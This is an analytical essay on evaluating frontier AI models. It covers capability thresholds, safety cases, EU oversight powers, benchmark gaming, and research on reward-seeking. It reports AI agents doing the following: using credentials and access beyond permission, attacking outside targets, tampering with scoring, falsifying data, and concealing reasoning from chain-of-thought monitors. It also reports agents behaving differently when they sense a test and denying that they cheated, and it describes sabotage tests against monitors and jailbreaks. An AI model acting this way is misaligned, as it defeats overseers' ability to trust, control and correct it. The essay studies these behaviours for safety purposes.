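Astra was trained to refuse dangerous questions, so it may know the answer to a question it refuses. Counting every refusal as correct gives the highest score the model could have earned. On the know-how test, this adds 16 correct answers out of 60 questions and moves Astra from below the threshold to above it. With refusals counted this way, Astra passed three of the four thresholds, so OpenAI treated it as High.

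The four tests for the Critical threshold use laboratory data, most of it unpublished. In one, Astra predicts how well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals. Astra did not reach the threshold on any of the four. On three of them, OpenAI also tested a version that does not refuse requests. That version did not reach the thresholds either, so refusals probably do not explain Astra's results on those tests. But the thresholds for those three tests are preliminary and rest partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

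### Experts and outside testers

OpenAI rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, ordinary research tools and up to 64 helper agents, and told it to break into the browser. They supervised the test for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and after another 12 hours it had adapted the attack to the official release. It also broke the protections of an operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

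In its own tests, the security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 problems in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Other testers attacked the safeguards by looking for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to help with something it should refuse. Four private organisations received information that ordinary users lack, such as which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help write attacks.

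### Tests of behaviour

A model may be able to do something but never do it unless asked, so developers also test what it tends to do. In one of OpenAI's tests, a second AI model denies the model being tested permission to run a command. Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. When the obstacle was a warning, such as an "access denied" message, Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

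The July incident, in which OpenAI's escaped agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, led to another test. OpenAI gave the models extremely difficult hacking problems and planted an easier target in nearby equipment that was off limits. Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra in none.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, using simulated tools. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. In one of Astra's runs, a user had asked it to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra extracted a secret access key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages, without asking for permission.

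The UK AI Security Institute built a similar test with a less reassuring result. It simulated a hard cybersecurity exercise in which internet access seemed to have been switched on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the exercise and attacked outside targets. For example, it wrote malicious code for open-source projects and invented identities to deceive their developers. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected its actions.

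### From results to release

OpenAI's ratings determine which safeguards a model needs. A Critical rating does not in itself prevent release. Staff describe the safeguards in an internal report, a Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide whether the safeguards are sufficient. Outside testers supplied evidence.

| Finding | Response | What OpenAI reports changing |
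|---|---|---|
| Earlier models refused unreliably in some areas | Better training against jailbreaks | The model |
| Astra is Critical for cybersecurity | Encrypted model files, stricter isolation, monitoring of tool use, limited access to advanced hacking abilities | Safeguards |
| Searches found new jailbreaks | Unspecified mitigations | Model or safeguards |
| Astra can hide its reasoning better than Sol | Disclosure and more research | Nothing yet |
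| Astra attacked outside targets in the UK simulations | Disclosure and more tests | Nothing yet |
| Astra searched for passwords and keys more often than Sol | Disclosure | Nothing yet |

The clearest change to the model addressed weaknesses that testers had found in earlier models, so an assessment that comes too late to change one model can still influence the design of the next. The Critical rating led OpenAI to add safeguards around a hacking ability that remains in the model. OpenAI has a reason to keep the ability, since defenders use it to find and repair flaws.

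Anthropic uses thresholds in a similar way. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, it treats the model as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons but not new ones, and applies matching safeguards. The card also reports that, without its production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests to act as an agent less often than any other model in the comparison. The release decision can also differ by user. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but anyone can use Fable, which has stronger safeguards, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

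An outside test can also lead to a correction before release. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, got access to OpenAI's next flagship model on 26 October, before it went on sale on 17 November. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening of dangerous DNA orders when its external filters were off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. SecureBio says the versions it tested shared the same underlying model and differed in their safeguards, so OpenAI may have fixed the problem without retraining. Versions with the full safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so a test of the finished product alone would have missed the problem.

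OpenAI's decision to accept the change in Astra's reasoning is harder to defend. Like other recent models, Astra writes out a chain of thought before it answers, and monitors read it for signs of misbehaviour. Astra writes down less of its reasoning than Sol did and has more control over what it writes. When told to follow a rule about its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, it succeeded 60.9% of the time in chains of moderate length, compared with 16.1% for Sol. OpenAI released Astra anyway because it had done better in the behaviour tests. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour in the replayed coding tasks by judging the chain of thought, so some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 could be because Astra's reasoning revealed less.

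### What a failed attempt is worth

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. When a model fails a test, the failure may reflect the tester's effort more than the model's limits. OpenAI's experts would have recorded a failure in the browser test if they had stopped after a day. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, although OpenAI's team saw Astra defeat a hardened operating system. The targets and the time allowed may explain the difference, but Irregular's result alone would have made Astra look less dangerous.

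A model's failure on a test is stronger evidence that it lacks an ability if the test was likely to reveal that ability. Suppose a tester starts out 50% sure that a model has some ability. A failure lowers that probability to about 9% if the test would reveal the ability nine times in ten, but only to about 41% if it would reveal it three times in ten. For a new model, nobody knows which detection rate is closer to the truth. OpenAI calls its evaluations a lower bound on a model's abilities, because better prompts, more training or longer runs could bring out more.

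Tests of behaviour have a different limit, since by the 3/n rule a series of tests without a failure rules out only failures that are common under similar prompts. Astra never attacked the forbidden target in OpenAI's exercise, but it attacked outside targets in 12% of the UK institute's runs. Both tests concerned hacking exercises that had become too difficult, so even a fairly small change of setting can matter. Detecting rare failures also takes many runs. At the rate of 2 in 500, a tester would have had a 67% chance of seeing no failures in 100 runs.

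Attackers do not choose their prompts at random. Astra resisted 99.79% of hidden instructions in OpenAI's automated tests. If each attempt were independent, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. The security company Gray Swan, using attacks collected from competitions, estimated 8.5%, which was still much lower than Sol's 27.0%.

A model can also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, had three days to test Astra and saw it falsify data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one task. But at high reasoning effort, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 41% of samples. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

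### Unable, contained or trustworthy

Test results alone do not make an argument that a model is safe. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the main arguments a developer could make.

The simplest safety argument is that the model cannot cause the harm, even if someone tries to make it. OpenAI uses this argument to claim that Astra is not Critical in biology. The argument is easy to understand, but its evidence is that attempts to produce the harm failed, and it stops holding as models improve. In September OpenAI rated Astra below High for self-improvement. Eleven weeks later it rated the successor High, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported.

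If the model can cause harm, the developer can argue that safeguards would prevent it, which Clymer and colleagues call a control argument. The natural test is to have the model attack the safeguards. OpenAI told Astra to sabotage a copy of some of the company's systems, for example by running a model without monitoring, and to hide this behind ordinary coding work. A specialised monitor that read both Astra's reasoning and its actions caught nearly every attempt. The monitoring system OpenAI actually uses sometimes failed to raise the top-priority alert that summons its security team. That system also doesn't hold up each of the agent's actions, so harm can occur before it steps in.

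The remaining possibility is that the model could do harm and get past the safeguards but would not try. This trustworthiness argument matters most for very capable models and is the hardest to support. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines it with the other two arguments. The report claims that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is "very unlikely", based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, a review of the training Anthropic actually used, and its alignment tests.

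Taken separately, these four lines of evidence lead Anthropic only to "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate pieces of evidence can justify a stronger conclusion, but only if they would not all be wrong for the same reason. Models that were good at hiding their aims might have misled Anthropic both in its experience with earlier models and in its latest tests, which would be a common-cause failure. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complained that the company had measured how often a later model recognised tests but had barely estimated how this changed the model's behaviour.

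Clymer and colleagues add a fourth argument for future use, in which people rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have proved credible. Anthropic's report already includes a review by Claude.

### The missing specification

The insulin pump's safety case could start from a design document because engineers knew what each part should do and could test whether it did. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, argue that this approach does not work for AI models, because developers discover the models' abilities only after training. Developers also often lack an agreed standard of correct behaviour, so they compare a model with an existing system. Most of OpenAI's results on Astra's behaviour are comparisons with its predecessor, Sol. They show improvement but do not establish that Astra is safe enough.

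OpenAI trains its models to follow a specification called the Model Spec, which sets out how they should behave. A tester can check answers against it. But OpenAI did not build the models from it part by part, so engineers cannot divide the top claim into claims about components and test each one, as they could with the pump. Developers can also write ordinary specifications for the software around a model, including its tools and permissions.

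Lee and colleagues acknowledge that traditional safety cases already deal with probabilities, human behaviour and gradual change. They want to adapt safety cases to AI, using arguments that developers update as they discover new abilities in a model. When a company builds on another developer's model, the developer may also change it without notice, leaving the company with a safety case for a model it no longer uses.

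*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for the US Department of Defense. It warns that many testing methods were developed for predictable systems and that nobody can test a complex model under all conditions. Under the framework, a system keeps its approval only if staff continue to monitor and retest it.

### Is testing afterwards the best available method?

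The case for post-hoc assessment is that nobody has a better way to find out what a new model can do. OpenAI's experts could not have deduced from GPT-6.2 Astra's training plan that it would break into a browser in 29 hours. AI models are also easier to correct late than chemical plants, as OpenAI showed when it quickly repaired Astra's refusals.

Critics can reply that a developer who has already paid for the training will usually add safeguards rather than remove the ability. Time for testing is also often short. The UK institute could not finish its tests of whether monitors can follow Astra when it works as an agent. Testing can also be dangerous, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

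Testing is the best available way to discover a model's abilities, but it is a poor substitute for design once a developer knows which ability it wants to prevent. Filtering the training data has worked in small models, and cutting an agent off from the internet works however skilled the model is. Developers can also test regularly during training, while they can still change the training. Such tests could reveal trends like the one OpenAI found in Astra, whose control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning.

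For now, the case for testing a finished model is strongest when the results can stop its release. After the July incident, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it widely. These tests can stop a model at an earlier stage, when fewer people are exposed to it.

### What the EU can require

In the European Union, the company's decision is no longer final. The AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them, including with adversarial tests, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

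The Commission can demand documents from a developer and evaluate the model itself if these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts and require access to the model, including its source code. If an evaluation raises serious and well-founded concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's sale or order its withdrawal. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

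This is a power to check and correct, and developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model. The Commission's evaluators have the advantage of not trying to sell the model, but they face the same limits as everyone else. If they fail to elicit an ability, that is no stronger evidence that the model lacks it than if another evaluator had failed.

The Act also largely excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether the exclusion applies when a test's designers meant to keep it sealed but the agent got out.

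## When AI results are fitted to the test

The European Commission's evaluators will have to judge AI models largely by test results, which, like crash ratings and emissions readings, can improve even when the product has not. Developers can let test questions into the training data, publish only their better scores, or test a defence only against attacks it was designed to stop.

An AI model can also become fitted to a test without anyone intending it. At Volkswagen, somebody had to write the software that recognised an emissions test. But a model trained to earn a high score may learn what earns the score and do that, even where the developer wanted something else.

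### Test questions in the training data

Developers collect much of their training text from the internet, where many test questions and answers also appear. A model trained on the answers can repeat them, so its score partly measures memorization.

Hugh Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They wrote about 1,200 new problems to match a popular public set in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and the drop tended to be larger for models that could more easily reproduce the old ones. The leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets, so leakage had inflated some models' scores but did not account for the performance of the best ones.

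If the questions in a safety test leak into a model's training data, the model can look more or less dangerous than it is. Memorised answers make it look more dangerous on a test of dangerous knowledge. On a test of refusals, it can look safer than it is, because it may refuse those exact requests but comply with slightly different ones.

### Choosing which scores to publish

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025), Meta privately tested 27 variants there before it released its Llama 4 models. The site let some companies test variants privately and publish only the score they chose.

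Suppose 27 variants are equally good, and luck moves each one's score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest score will be about 20 points above that variant's true level. Readers can allow for this only if they know how many variants the company tried.

Developers also choose which safety tests to report. A reader can compare the system cards of successive models and ask why a test is no longer reported. There may be a good reason, such as every recent model getting full marks, but the developer should be able to give it.

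### Safety scores that rise with ability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues combined each model's results on many tests of ability into one measure of general capability, then checked how closely the models' safety scores followed it. Scores on well-known tests of truthfulness and moral judgement had correlations with capability of about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. Scores on most tests of social bias did not follow capability closely. On a safety test that does, a developer could train a larger model, do no safety work, and still report progress on safety.

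A test with a high correlation can still be useful, because a model that knows more will make fewer false statements by mistake, which benefits its users. But many readers would expect a truthfulness test to measure whether a model would deceive someone when it knows the truth, and the score is little evidence of that.

Some newer tests seem to measure more than general ability. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes results that Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* began publishing in December 2026. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places for not cheating on tasks, but Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest at resisting hidden instructions. If both scores depended only on general ability, they would rank the models in roughly the same order.

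### Defences that had met only old attacks

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Human attackers in a competition with more than 500 entrants beat every defence they faced.

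The original tests may have been honest. Researchers can test a defence only against attacks they know about or can invent, and few want to spend months breaking their own work. But a real attacker can read the published paper before attacking. A thousand failed attempts with old attacks are therefore weak evidence that the defence will stop an attacker who has studied it.

Nasr and colleagues put more effort into their attacks than many real attackers would, so 90% is not a forecast of how often these defences will fail in use. But for anyone who expected a determined attacker, the near-zero figures were much less accurate than the 90% figure.

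### How a reward teaches a model to please its grader

In reinforcement learning, the grader that scores each attempt may be a simple program or another AI model, and it can make mistakes.

In a hypothetical set of 100 programming tasks, the grader is sound for 95 and accepts a shortcut for the other 5. A model that does what its developers intended passes 60 of the 95 and 3 of the 5. An equally skilled model that does whatever the grader accepts passes the same 60 and all 5. The totals are 63 and 65, so training favours the second model's behaviour. The developers cannot tell the two models apart on the 95 sound tasks, because both give the same answers.

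Similarly, if the ordering model at the invented plant loses points whenever the tank's alarm sounds, it could raise its score by ordering carefully or by persuading somebody to set the alarm higher.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This is broader than reward hacking. A model might learn a single trick for passing programming tests without representing the grader, while a reward-seeking model would change its behaviour if it came to believe the grader rewarded something else.

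### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, used that difference to measure reward-seeking. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles and training manuals, about an invented world. In one version of this world, OpenAI's grader prefers one style of programming and users prefer another. In the other version, the preferences are the other way round. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each version, gave both copies the same programming tasks, and calculated

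gap = R(grader prefers A, users prefer B) − R(grader prefers B, users prefer A)

where R is the share of programs written in style A. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative gap means that it sides with users.

The documents had to give the two parties opposing preferences. In early experiments that described only one party's preference, models inferred that other parties would want the same thing, so a model that followed the grader's preference might have been trying to please the user. The researchers also chose matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks, because neither answer is better. They repeated the comparison with OpenAI's leadership in place of users, and with fictional European Union laws that they expected to have little influence.

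To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to favour different known parties and tested whether it could identify the party each model favoured. It mostly worked for the models trained to favour the grader and OpenAI's leadership. For the model trained to favour users, the method pointed slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training, which is plausible because that model started out leaning towards the grader.

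They then studied four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader, regardless of which party the documents set against it. The gaps changed much less when the documents set two other parties against each other, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to the documents generally.

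In a more serious experiment, the documents set honesty against finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then either keep its word or break the promise to complete the work. This is how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
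|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

When both versions believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the late version broke fewer promises than the early one. A developer who tested them only under that condition would have concluded that training had made the model more honest. The other column shows that its honesty had come to depend much more on what it thought would be rewarded.

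These percentages do not apply to the o3 that OpenAI released, because these versions had no safety training and the documents changed their behaviour. Before reading any documents, the early version broke its promise much more often than either copy did afterwards. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much text about honesty made both copies more honest.

The trend is more convincing than any single percentage. It also appeared in a second honesty test, in which the model had a reason to falsify a report. However, the increase was smaller and the evidence was mixed on two of the four main sets of programming tasks. All the evidence comes from one training run, and most of the tasks were short and simple.

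Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training by the research organisation Redwood Research. On a set of short tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other. The documents never mentioned these models' tricks, so training on the documents had probably taught the models something more general about satisfying graders.

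In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the work on a different model, the open model Olmo 3, and found no such effect when comparing versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This is a reason not to assume that every training run produces reward-seeking. It is weaker evidence that Olmo is free of it, because Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, and they warned that a negative result on a new model could mean only that the documents had not worked.

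### Why more varied training may not help

When a model has learned the wrong lesson, developers usually train it on more varied examples, including some where that lesson gives the wrong answer. This training may make reward-seeking worse.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training will favour strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as seeking reward.

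Suppose a developer has the budget for 10,000 training attempts, split evenly across kinds of task. With 10 kinds, a trick that works on only one has 1,000 attempts in which to earn a reward. With 1,000 kinds, it has 10. Working out what the grader rewards can earn a reward in all 10,000 attempts either way, so adding variety gives narrow tricks fewer chances without reducing the chances for this strategy.

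A blog post, *Physics of RL*, had reached the same hypothesis with a simple mathematical model. In that model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training is varied enough. Each time the starting probability falls tenfold, the variety needed grows by a roughly constant factor.

We can't tell from a simple model how strong this effect is when a company trains a large language model. But Højmark and colleagues give a separate reason to doubt the usual remedy, which is to add examples with sound graders. A skilled reward-seeker already gives the intended answer on those examples, so training on them corrects nothing.

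### How often agents cheat

Lu and Bengio recount that in OpenAI's July 2026 incident, agents attacked an outside company mainly to learn how the test would grade them. Several groups have since published figures on how common less dramatic forms of cheating are.

Gray Swan gives agents ordinary jobs in 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which they cheat. Faisal explains that the scenarios cover 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one run, an agent freeing up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report it.

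| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences in rank mean little, but the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be luck. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, which suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating.

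OpenAI's low rates contrast sharply with June's result, when the testing organisation METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same set-up. The two tests differ, so comparing them can't establish the size of the improvement. OpenAI may have made its models less inclined to cheat, or the models may have learned to avoid the kinds of cheating that testers look for.

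Cheating can seriously distort tests of ability too. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every run. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found far less cheating, including one by a US government agency that reported it in 0.3% of records. Inflated scores make models look more capable than they are. This errs on the side of caution in a test of dangerous abilities, but a company that wants a model to defend its network would overestimate what it was buying.

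The strictest instructions not to cheat reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before.

All five leading models that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put through cybersecurity tests also cheated, and most would not admit to doing anything wrong when asked, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI used another AI model to look for cheating in the test records, and it treats its figures as minimums because that model may have missed some cases.

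Most of these figures describe agents working alone. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. When the instructions said that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was any work to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

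The habit also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, compared with 32% of agents that had seen none. A company that tests one agent and then deploys a team of them may therefore see much more cheating than it did in the test. Hiding a detected cheat from the other agents is probably more useful than labelling it as wrong.

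### Secret tests and realistic ones

The obvious way to prevent leakage is to keep test questions secret, as Gray Swan does, but outsiders then cannot check whether the questions are fair. Secret tests can also become less reliable with repeated use. If a developer submits many versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score, the model becomes fitted to the test even though nobody at the company has read a question.

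In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) planted opportunities to cheat in an existing set of computing tasks, designed so that software can reliably detect whether an agent takes them. This avoids relying on a person or an AI model to recognise cheating, but it can count only the planted cheats. Efroni also published everything, so developers may end up training future models on the tasks.

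Keeping test questions secret does much less to prevent reward-seeking. A model that tries to satisfy its grader does not need to have seen the questions before. It only needs to infer that it is being tested and guess what the grader will reward.

Models can recognise tests and behave differently in them, so testers have good reason to use data from actual use, as OpenAI did when it replayed its staff's coding tasks. But this data contains people's private information, and severe failures are rare in it. It also reflects what people asked of earlier models, and they may ask more of the next one. Testers cannot safely let an untested agent act on real systems, so they have to simulate the tools, and a poor simulation makes the test easier to recognise.

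### Who does the testing

Outside evaluators have less reason than a developer to hope for a good score, though they may still depend on developers for access and income. Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Regulators could assign the evaluators themselves, a remedy that worked for Gujarat's factories.

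Developers increasingly use AI models as auditors, and training can also fit these auditors to a score. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to question other models and find hidden bad behaviour. They first scored each investigation separately and used that score as the reward. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established.

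Rosu and Wang got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model and reward the better one. They also had to include harmless models in the training to keep false alarms rare. The resulting auditor matched a much stronger model overall. Anyone who relies on an AI auditor should therefore ask how its developers rewarded it and whether they tested it on harmless models.

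### Keeping the measure out of training

If developers train a model to do well on a measure, they can no longer use that measure as independent evidence. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model punished for misbehaving may learn only that graders punish it in that kind of situation. Its score would then improve while its behaviour elsewhere stayed the same.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) provides experimental evidence of a closely related danger. The researchers penalised a model for writing about cheating in its chain of thought. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down that it intended to. Developers relying on a chain-of-thought monitor would have seen an apparent improvement while losing their best means of detecting the problem.

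A developer can reserve some tests for the release decision and use others to improve the model. This separation is hard to maintain, because a developer whose model fails a reserved test will want to fix the problem and rerun the test to check the fix. After a few rounds, the reserved test has become part of development, even if none of its questions entered the training data. The developer then needs a new test of the same behaviour, preferably written by people who have not seen the fix.

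The same limit applies to the gap that Højmark and colleagues measure. They suggest tracking it during training, because a sudden rise could be a sign that a grader is rewarding something developers did not intend. Developers could then repair the grader, removing the reward for cheating. If developers instead trained the model until the gap disappeared, they would not know whether it had stopped seeking reward or had learned to pass this test too.
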